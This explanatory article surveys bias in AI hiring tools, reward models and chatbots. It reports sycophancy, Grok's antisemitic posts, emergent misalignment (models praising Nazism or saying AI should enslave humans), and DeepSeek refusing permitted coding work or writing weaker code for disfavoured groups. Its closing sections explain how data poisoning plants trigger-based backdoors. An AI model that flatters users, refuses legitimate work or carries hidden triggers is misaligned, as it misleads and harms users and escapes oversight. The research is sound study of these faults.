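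The claim in Stanford HAI's summary that these tools "increase racial bias" goes further than the evidence. Showing an increase would require a comparison with how the same employers chose applicants before they used pymetrics, or would have chosen them without it. Bommasani and colleagues mention that the economists who sent the invented applications found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. The two studies measured different things, but the figure is a reminder that other ways of screening can be biased too.

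The assessment company Harver has owned pymetrics since 2022. Harver did not respond to a request for comment, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

### The Workday lawsuit

An American court is considering whether job applicants can hold a software vendor responsible for this kind of harm. Derek Mobley sued Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, in 2023. He claims its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

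In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age-discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, the judge let claims under California law go ahead because Workday has its headquarters in the state (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*). The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability.

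Workday opposed those classes on 10 November 2026 and asked the judge to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the company calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday also says that two companies built the three features in dispute and trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. More than 11,500 organisations use its software.

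These differences between employers are a good reason to measure bias separately for each position, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend. Workday can also use them in court to argue against a group case. If the judge agrees, members of the age group would have to sue individually, and a single applicant seldom has the records needed to calculate an impact ratio for even one job. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027. The court has not yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

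## Language models trained on human ratings

Chatbots such as ChatGPT learn partly from raters' choices between answers during preference training, much as the hiring models learned from employers' past choices of staff. A rater's judgement is a proxy label for a good answer, and it can be inaccurate, just as cost was an inaccurate proxy for illness.

### From a rating to a reward

Preference training starts with a model that can already follow instructions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the model writes four to nine answers to each prompt and annotators rank them from best to worst. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts in this way for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, each with a chosen answer and a rejected one.

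Developers then train the reward model on these pairs. It takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). If *y*₁ is the chosen answer and *y*₂ the rejected one, the usual loss for a pair is:

loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a predicted chance that a rater picks *y*₁. Equal scores mean a 50% chance and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the predicted chance is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss over all pairs, using the raters' choices but not their reasons.

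In the last step, a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its new answers increase this quantity:

average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

The distance, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the model's probabilities move away from their starting values. The number β sets how much this distance reduces the reward.

This step can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong one in the model. Suppose raters see two equally good answers, one in standard English and one in a dialect, and choose the standard one 60% of the time. The score gap that best fits their choices is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the original model wrote each version half the time, optimal training multiplies the odds of the standard version by e^(0.41/β). With β at 1, the model writes standard English 60% of the time, the same rate at which raters chose it. With β at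 0.1, the odds rise to about 58 to 1, or 98% of the time.

Bias can enter through the choice of raters, the qualities they unintentionally reward, and the way the reward model scores text unlike its training examples. Optimisation then amplifies that bias. Agreement is a well-known example of a quality rewarded unintentionally. Timoneda explains that raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so models learn to agree with users, a fault called sycophancy.

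Replacing the human raters with an AI doesn't necessarily prevent sycophancy. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 12B rank answers under Anthropic's published principles for its model Claude. Those principles discourage sycophancy, but the reward the researchers fitted to Gemma's rankings still gave extra points for it.

### When the biased answer is also the better one

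Raters can teach a model even a bias they dislike. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) showed this in *Alignment Tampering* with a deliberately rigged model. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B to respond to prompts containing "can you" about half the time with a well-written answer that mentioned the word "AI", and otherwise with a poor answer that did not. The unneeded keyword was a harmless stand-in for a bias.

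OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best answer with the worst. Only the better answer had the keyword in 41% of the pairs, and only the worse one did in 0.12%. In a survey with human raters, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

When two answers had similar content and differed mainly in whether they contained the keyword "AI", GPT-4.1 chose the one without it 79% of the time. But the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings gave the higher score to the answer with the keyword in 77% of such pairs. After optimisation, the share of the language model's answers that contained the keyword rose from 19% to 100%. A milder method, which leaves the model unchanged and picks the highest-scoring of 16 answers, raised the share from 20% to 60%. Hahm and colleagues found similar increases with the milder method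 for nine other biases, including claims that one sex is superior and promotion of particular brands.

The experiment depends on a strong link between bias and quality that the researchers created. When they made both kinds of answer equally good, the bias did not grow. No one knows how often such links arise naturally, but dialect is a plausible case. A model trained on little African American English may write it badly. Raters who give those answers low scores for quality would also train the reward model to give the dialect low scores.

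Gaebler and colleagues traced a more familiar bias, gender stereotyping, from the ratings to the finished model. A language model recommended one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, to people who differed only in name and pronouns. The researchers altered a growing share of the preference labels to favour the stereotypical job. They trained ordinary reward models on these labels, used those models to pick the best answers, and fine-tuned language models on those answers. The more labels they altered, the more often OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B recommended the stereotypical job. It also began to recommend films by gender, although its fine-tuning had included only jobs. Results for Gemma and Qwen models were similar.

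The same paper tests a remedy. The reward is a weighted sum of scores on 89 written criteria, such as accuracy or overstated certainty, instead of one opaque score. One criterion measures whether the model treats people differently by gender, but not which gender benefits, so biased labels can't easily make the reward model favour a stereotype. With this reward, the share of stereotypical recommendations barely changed, however many labels the researchers had altered. Similarly, the model in the health-care example improved without inputs that had helped it predict a faulty label. The fine-tuning used a fixed set of candidate answers, though, and a model under continued optimisation might learn to exploit the criteria.

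### Open and hidden prejudice

The best-known evidence on dialect comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). African American English has its own grammar, in which speakers can use an unchanging "be" for things that happen habitually. Hofmann and colleagues gave language models tweets in this dialect and in standard English, and asked what the writer was like without mentioning race. In one set of 2,019 pairs, both versions had the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and its standard equivalent.

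The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that three of the older models linked most strongly with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Surveys from 1933 and 1951 had found the same words among white Americans' stereotypes of Black people. The models also tended to match speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. Cook, soldier and guard were among the jobs most associated with it, and psychologist, professor and economist were among the least.

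The researchers also gave the models hypothetical criminal trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. For defendants described as having committed first-degree murder, the models chose the death penalty over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. Real courts don't decide cases this way, so these figures measure an association with dialect rather than a likely error rate. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against nonstandard writing can't explain it.

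When the researchers asked about African Americans by name, the picture reversed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models with preference training, gave only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant". To isolate the effect of human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, an earlier model without it. They rated the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

| | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
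|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Shown text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The improvement in the first row is statistically significant, but the change in the second is not. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter out open racism because they recognise it, while common rating datasets contain no examples that would train a model to treat speakers of both dialects equally. They sometimes describe the hidden prejudice as stronger in models trained with human feedback, but their comparison supports only the claim that the gap between open and hidden prejudice widened, since the hidden kind stayed about the same. OpenAI also changed other parts of the training between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so human feedback may not account for the whole difference.

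### What reward models do with dialect

These were models from 2023 or earlier, and outsiders could not inspect the reward models behind GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Researchers have since tested reward models that anyone can download. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) took 1,843 prompts, each with a known better and worse answer, and used grammar and spelling rules to turn them into African American English. They checked how often each of 17 reward models still scored the better answer higher. Accuracy fell for all 17, by an average of four percentage points, and the fall was statistically significant for 12.

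Some of these errors affect safety. When a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, one reward model scored a refusal higher than an answer that revealed the PIN. For the translated version, "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it gave the higher score to the answer that revealed the PIN.

All 17 models also gave higher scores to answers in standard English than to the same answers in the dialect, even when the user had written in the dialect. A language model optimised on these scores would learn to reply in standard English. Some users might not mind, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. But if the reward model penalises the dialect, users don't get to choose which one the chatbot uses.

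The evidence of a penalty is weaker for text that people wrote themselves. On 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly tweets, six reward models favoured standard English, nine favoured African American English and two showed no significant difference. Awkward translations could therefore explain part of the penalty in the main test. Speakers of the dialect rated one of the two translation methods only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. But the tweets are a poor test because they do not answer a prompt, so the researchers had to score them with the prompt left blank.

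Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found a less consistent pattern. She gave ten reward models reasoning problems in standard English and African American English, with the same correct answer after both versions of a problem, so a fair model would score them equally. Eight of the ten showed a significant difference, but its direction depended on the task. Scores were higher for standard English on algorithm problems and for African American English on logic and planning, though all these differences were small. For one developer's reward models based on Meta's Llama 8B, instruction tuning reversed the preference.

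The two studies may be compatible, because Mire and colleagues found the clearest penalty for answers in African American English, while Elle changed only the questions. Together they suggest that current reward models penalise a chatbot more consistently than a user for writing in the dialect.

### The part that comes before the ratings

Elle's other tests show why better ratings alone are unlikely to remove the difference. She examined nine models with between 1 and 12 billion parameters before any instruction or preference training. All nine were worse at predicting African American English than standard English. On average, the probability they gave each small piece of text was a little over half as high in the dialect as in standard English.

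One possible cause of the accuracy gap between dialects was the tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces before a model reads it. Tokenizers split dialect spellings into more pieces, so "buildin'" may become three where "building" is one. Elle made the trained versions of the models read letter by letter instead. The gap grew in five models and shrank in four, so how the text was split during use can't be the main cause.

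The gap also persists in newer and larger models. Elle tested models including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on mathematics, logic, algorithms and planning, and every model family did worse when the question was in African American English. In the smaller models, the dialect lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while typing errors and translation into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2. Elle did not train any models, so her results can't show how much each stage of training contributes to the gap.

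### Stereotypes in step-by-step reasoning

Newer models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers can look for hidden associations in those steps too. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, adapted a psychological test in which people sort words more slowly when the required pairing goes against a stereotype. They told a model, for example, to sort men's names under "career" and women's names under "family", then to do the reverse. They counted the tokens, or pieces of text, in the model's reasoning instead of timing it.

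Lee and Lai gave ten such tests to five models. OpenAI's o3-mini used significantly more tokens for the unexpected pairing in nine of them, and 53% more on average. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 8B mostly showed the same pattern. All five models also used more tokens to pair flowers with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones, so the test detects any unfamiliar association. Using extra tokens is not the same as making a biased decision, and Lee and Lai warn against treating the test as a direct equivalent of human implicit bias.

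Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used *more* tokens for the stereotypical pairing on most of the race and gender tests. Nearly all refusals were in the race tests. About 85% of o3-mini's refusals came when the instruction went against the stereotype, while 84% of Claude's came when it followed the stereotype. Lee and Lai think the companies' different preference training probably explains this, though they had no earlier versions of the models to compare.

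Reasoning can also reduce hidden bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with reasoning switched on and off on a task in which they assign words such as "home" or "work" to one of two groups. Reasoning reduced stereotyped choices, but only in some cases. This is compatible with Lee and Lai's result, which concerned the effort behind an answer rather than the answer itself, because a model could take extra steps to avoid a stereotyped choice.

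### Accents

Speech models receive cues to a person's background that a transcript would leave out. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) used an AI judge to compare the answers these models gave to people with different accents. Answers to speakers with an Eastern European accent won 31.6% of their comparisons and lost overall to those for every other accent. The models were equally polite, with 88% of the comparisons for respectfulness ending in ties, but they gave some speakers less helpful advice. Similarly, GPT-3.5 described African Americans favorably while linking their dialect with bad qualities.

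The size of the difference depends on the model and the judging method. Average helpfulness differed between accents by up to 0.59 points in LFM2-Audio but by only 0.14 in Qwen3-Omni. When the judge instead picked the best and worst answers from a group, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English.

*VIBE* (2026) tested speech models on two collections of accented English with different speakers and sentences. Models with more accent bias on one collection tended to have more on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.76. In the second collection, which has only 24 speakers, the average bias score was 8.25 when users asked for advice and 1.97 when the model reviewed job candidates, so testing only the hiring task would have missed most of the bias. Neither study compares models before and after preference training, so the ratings may not be the cause of the bias.

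### Whose opinions the reward favours

Political lean is harder to assess than dialect bias because many political questions have no correct answer. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) instead measured whose opinions reward models favour. She gave seven models 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, converted each model's scores for the possible answers into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

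The choice of reward model had the largest effect on how closely the scores matched people's opinions overall. But the groups whose opinions were matched best were largely the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The scores were closest to the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education. Instructions to take a particular group's point of view did not remove the bias.

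This result doesn't fit the common view that chatbots reflect the opinions of educated liberals, and the method may partly explain the discrepancy. If a reward model gives all the answers similar scores, the conversion makes the opinions attributed to it look evenly divided. The model will then seem close to any group whose members disagree among themselves.

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and its values come from that model as well as from raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces differences between reward models built on Llama and on Google's Gemma back to the pre-trained versions. The differences persisted when the researchers trained new reward models on Llama and Gemma using the same source and amount of rating data.

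Gaebler and colleagues shifted the politics of three finished models by changing the reward. They increased the weight on conservative arguments, reduced the weight on liberal ones by the same amount, and fine-tuned the models on the answers that scored best. All three became more conservative, including on topics left out of the training. Varying the weights moved the models across a political range about as wide as that of existing chatbots. The researchers chose these weights deliberately, but a reward model that picked up a similar lean from its raters would presumably have a similar effect.

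### Why political tests disagree

Language models often lean left on political questionnaires, but their responses can vary with the test, the prompt and the language. In one study cited in Timoneda's review, 25 of 26 models landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, a popular online test. In another, most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. Other research in the review found that the answers depended more on the prompt than on the model. Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English.

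A system's answers can also depend on the user. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, in which scripted users revealed their politics in small talk, asked about an issue and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT adopted the views of every kind of user, and Google's Gemma refused them all. Claude gave its position to 35% of strongly conservative users and to almost nobody else, while xAI's Grok agreed only with conservatives. Every system agreed with the user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

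A single left–right score would hide all of this. GPT, for example, could appear moderate because it agreed with both sides. We would expect this behaviour if raters reward agreement, but companies also deliberately give their systems political instructions, and outsiders usually can't tell the effects of ratings and instructions apart.

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models matched requests about topics associated with the left and the right, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism, instead of asking for the models' own opinions. For example, GPT-5.5 produced a long list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and offered a critique of certain practices and movements.

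An AI judge scored how evenly each model framed the two sides and how helpful its answers were. Phan and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, with rewards for even framing and for helpfulness, using about 500 prompts for each:

| Model | Even framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
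| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The second measure is needed because a model could score well on even framing by giving everyone vague answers. Neither percentage shows which side a model favours. The comparison also gives the newly trained model an advantage, because the researchers used the same list of manipulation techniques to train and test it. However, they used a different AI judge for the test, and the model also improved on a separate test of how it values the lives of people of different races, religions and political views.

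### Improvement and overcorrection

Preference training has reduced some biases. Timoneda credits it with making offensive answers, common in older models, much less likely, and Hofmann and colleagues measured a large improvement in what models say openly about African Americans. It works best when developers identify a fault and reward answers that avoid it. When Gaebler and colleagues found that their reward favoured sycophancy, they penalised it, and the models' ratings of a text then depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it.

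A correction can also go too far. In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) gave OpenAI's models short, childlike sentences and asked them to imagine the writer. The models nearly always attributed sentences with feminine stereotypes, such as one about a favourite doll, to girls, but they often attributed masculine ones to girls too. In *When Inclusion Turns Upside-Down*, Maier (2026) reports the results on a scale from 0 (every answer followed the stereotype) to 1 (every answer reversed it). GPT-3.5 scored 0.05 on feminine sentences and 0.54 on masculine ones. The later GPT-4o scored 0.03 and 0.25, so the imbalance had shrunk but not disappeared.

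The bias lies in the difference between the two scores. A departure from stereotype isn't a fault in itself, since girls play football and boys can like dolls.

In a second set of experiments, GPT-4 rated its agreement that it would be acceptable to abuse someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7. Its average rating was 4.2 when the victim was a man, but it answered 1 every time when the victim was a woman. Its ratings for torture, a graver act, did not differ significantly by the victim's gender. Fulgu and Capraro note that abuse, unlike torture, is central to public debate about violence against women. Here too, direct questioning did not reveal the bias, which disappeared when they asked GPT-4 to rank moral violations.

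Fulgu and Capraro had no version of these models without preference training, so they could not test whether it caused the asymmetry. GPT-3.5 attributed the sentence "I drew a boy with blonde curls" to a girl in nine of ten attempts and, when asked why, mentioned diversity in five of the nine. This is only a hint about the cause, because a model's explanation of its own answer may be just a plausible story, as with the triage models whose stated reasons never mentioned race.

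## Bias introduced on purpose

People sometimes change a language model's answers deliberately, whereas no one intended reward models to score African American English lower or a hospital's software to overlook illness in Black patients. An operator can rewrite the model's instructions, a developer can tune it to favor a political position, and an outsider can plant examples in its training data. The effects often go well beyond what these people intended.

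### Grok's changing instructions

Elon Musk's company xAI runs the chatbot Grok, which answers questions on the social network X when users tag it. Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each question, changed several times in 2025. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that such changes work quickly because they don't require retraining the model.

In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and found in its written reasoning an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that an xAI engineer blamed an employee who had thought the change would help, and said the company reversed it once users pointed it out.

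For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok answered questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim for which there is no evidence. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic (quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025)). The person had bypassed the company's review of prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI undid the change, promised more checks and began to publish Grok's prompts. In its statement, xAI did not explain why an instruction about one topic affected answers about unrelated ones.

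The July change was more general, and xAI made it openly. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". Over the weekend of 5 and 6 July, the company told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed the line about political incorrectness the same day.

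The company later gave a different cause. It said an update late on 7 July had brought back old code that made Grok imitate the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. The update was active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model", according to the apology in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The timing fits, since the worst posts appeared within those 16 hours, while the line about political incorrectness was already in place. However, the technology news site The Decoder reports that the old instructions also told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect statements. The two explanations overlap, so outsiders can't separate their effects.

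The effect of changing a prompt also depends on the model's training, because the model can respond only with what it has learned. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that Grok had learned partly from posts on X, where misinformation is common. A model trained on other text might have reacted differently to the same instructions.

The New York Times measured the more ordinary effects by asking Grok the same political questions as its prompt changed. By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy, according to The Decoder. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. Evidently, instructions can shift a model's politics considerably without replacing everything it learned in training.

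The next version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before answering questions about immigration, though The Decoder found no instruction to do so in its prompt. xAI said that the model, when asked what it thought, looked for its maker's views. The programmer Simon Willison noted that the company added a line to the prompt requiring "independent analysis". Outsiders could see this correction because xAI published its prompts, but they would not have found the fault by reading the prompts alone.

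### Diversity where history allows none

Google's image generator failed in the opposite political direction. The US executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) describes a "major AI model" that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. The order doesn't name the company, but the description matches Google's Gemini. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people in February 2024, after users shared images like these.

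An instruction to show people of different races and sexes makes sense for a request such as "a chief executive". The request leaves the person's appearance open, and the instruction corrects for training pictures that probably show mostly white men. The same instruction produces a false picture when the request is for the Founding Fathers, whose race and sex are known.

Grok's baseball answers had a similar fault. A standing instruction accompanies every request, including ones its writer didn't anticipate. Google could have limited the instruction to requests that leave race and sex open, but the model would then have had to judge which requests qualified. The order attributes the pictures to the model's training rather than to an instruction, but the pictures alone don't show which was the cause, because either could produce them.

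### DeepSeek's political tuning

An operator can delete an instruction in minutes, but tuning changes the model's internal numbers, so everyone who downloads the model gets the change too. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and forbid content that might undermine national unity, so Chinese developers have a legal reason to tune their models politically. DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, is designed to avoid political topics, according to a news item listed in OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025).

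Refusals are the easiest effect to measure. The American security company CrowdStrike asked the standard DeepSeek-R1 to write software for various customers. When the customer was Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, the model refused 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model sometimes planned the whole program in its reasoning and then declined to write it. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model directly, without the DeepSeek app's filters, so the refusals must come from the model itself. Such refusals aren't limited to Chinese models, since Google's chatbot has also refused to answer questions about Vladimir Putin.

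CrowdStrike also found an effect that a customer could easily miss. Its researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer that were irrelevant to the task, such as a bank in Taiwan, a hospital in the United States or no customer at all. They sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. Another language model rated the security of each program. In a sample of 85 programs that a person had also rated, it was 91% accurate at judging whether the code was vulnerable.

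CrowdStrike found that 19% of the programs DeepSeek-R1 wrote were vulnerable when the customer wasn't described, compared with 27.2% when the program was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about eight percentage points. References to Uyghurs and Falun Gong also led to significantly less secure code.

The Tibet figure is less certain than it looks. Each description accounts for 250 programs, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable ones, against about 48 without a description. If the programs were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about one comparison in 30. CrowdStrike had 120 descriptions to compare with the baseline, and it does not say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. The worse code for several politically sensitive groups is better evidence than any one rate, and the difference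 in refusals is far too large to be due to chance.

In a follow-up, the researchers repeatedly asked the model for a community website for Uyghurs. Every version had severe security flaws. In one, anybody could open the administrator's page and see users' data. In 35% of the versions, the model protected passwords badly or not at all. Websites for a football fan club had milder flaws, but CrowdStrike gives no rates for that comparison.

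CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained the model to write bad code, and an increase of eight points would be weak sabotage. The company suggests the increase is instead a side effect of political tuning, which may have linked words such as "Uyghurs" with bad qualities in general, so that the model behaves badly when they appear in a prompt. CrowdStrike offers this only as a possibility, but other researchers have shown that narrow training can have effects of this kind.

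### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code most of the time. It also began to give hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as praising Nazi ideology, giving dangerous advice and asserting that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this effect *emergent misalignment*. On a set of selected questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned in this way, compared with none of the original model's. For the newer GPT-4.1, the share was about 50%.

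Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect. The same insecure code apparently didn't either when the user in each example had asked for it, say for a computer security class. Betley and colleagues concluded that the model learns from the intent behind the examples as well as their content. Code that secretly harms the user implies an assistant with bad intentions, and the model generalises from that.

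Later work weakened the second comparison. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4.1 trained on the requested insecure code did give misaligned answers when the question contained cues from that training, such as a remark that the task was educational. The stated purpose had limited the misalignment to certain prompts but had not removed it.

Common remedies had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. But when the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled programming, 25% were misaligned. With insecure code making up only a fifth of the mixture, 22% still were. Further training on up to 10,000 good conversations didn't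 reliably remove the problem either.

A cue can be harmless in itself. In another experiment, a model was trained on recipes, and only the fish recipes were harmful. Afterwards the model responded normally to someone who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

These results make CrowdStrike's explanation plausible, because they show that narrow tuning can change unrelated behaviour and that a word in the prompt can trigger the change. But the training examples in these experiments were harmful, whereas political tuning would consist mainly of refusals and approved answers, which may not affect unrelated behaviour in the same way. A rival explanation is that the text DeepSeek used for pre-training already linked these groups with hostile or careless writing.

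A smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers often showed even larger differences between customers. So the association can probably pass from one model to another through answers alone, but this doesn't explain how R1 acquired it. A better test would be to tune DeepSeek's pre-trained model on politically neutral examples and repeat CrowdStrike's requests. If the security gap disappeared, political tuning would be the likely cause.

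### Planted documents

In the insecure-code experiments, the researchers chose all the fine-tuning data. An attacker who wants to bias a commercial model usually controls only a tiny part of its training data, such as some pages on the public web. Adding harmful examples to someone else's training data is called *data poisoning*. The attacker often wants to create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, so that normal tests don't find it.

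*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models almost impossible to poison. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, pre-trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The planted behaviour, writing gibberish when the trigger appeared, was harmless.

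About 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison models of every size, while 100 were too few. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them, even though the poisoned text made up only roughly one part in 600,000 of their training data. In smaller fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. Larger models learn more from each example, which may be why the extra clean text doesn't offset the poisoned text.

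Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors. The study did not test whether a similar number of documents could plant something subtler, such as a lower opinion of some group, and it included no model as large as today's leading ones. Still, it shows that developers can't rely on the size of their training data for protection.

### When clean data makes it worse

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can even strengthen a poison. Some of their experiments rely on the fact that a language model trained on another's output can pick up its traits from data that look meaningless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, for instance, training on lists of numbers from a misaligned model made a second model misaligned, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations,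 such as 666.

Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German, and the copy never answered in German. They then added 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users. A copy trained on this mixture answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

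The same thing happened with other kinds of data. The table gives the share of responses that showed the unwanted behaviour when the trigger was present.

| Behaviour | Poisoned data only | Poisoned data with similar clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reading other handwritten digits as a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

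The last row comes from a small image classifier, so the effect isn't limited to language models. In the misalignment test, the poisoned examples showed an assistant cheating on its tasks as instructed. Developers sometimes add such instructions during training to stop bad behavior from spreading to normal use. Here the instruction became the trigger, and the misalignment rate under an ordinary prompt stayed close to the untrained model's 4.3%.

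Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model, which a simplified version can illustrate. Suppose the tendency to answer in German is a sum of two parts:

tendency = 5*u* (if the prompt is a number task) + *v* (if it mentions Michael)

The number task has the factor 5 because it shapes the whole prompt, while the name is one word. Training fits the weights to the data while keeping them small, meaning a small *u*² + *v*². In the poisoned data, both features are always present and the tendency should be 1, so the weights must satisfy 5*u* + *v* = 1. The smallest that do are *u* = 5/26 and *v* = 1/26. The task then accounts for 96% of the tendency and the name for 4%. When Michael asks an ordinary question, only the name is present, and the model answers in English.

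The clean examples are number tasks that contain neither the name Michael nor any German, so 5*u* must equal 0. Then *v* must be 1, and the name alone is enough to produce the German. Unrelated clean data doesn't constrain *u*, which explains why general instruction data didn't produce the German backdoor. The regression doesn't explain why one of the models also learned the backdoor from poisoned data alone when there was enough of it.

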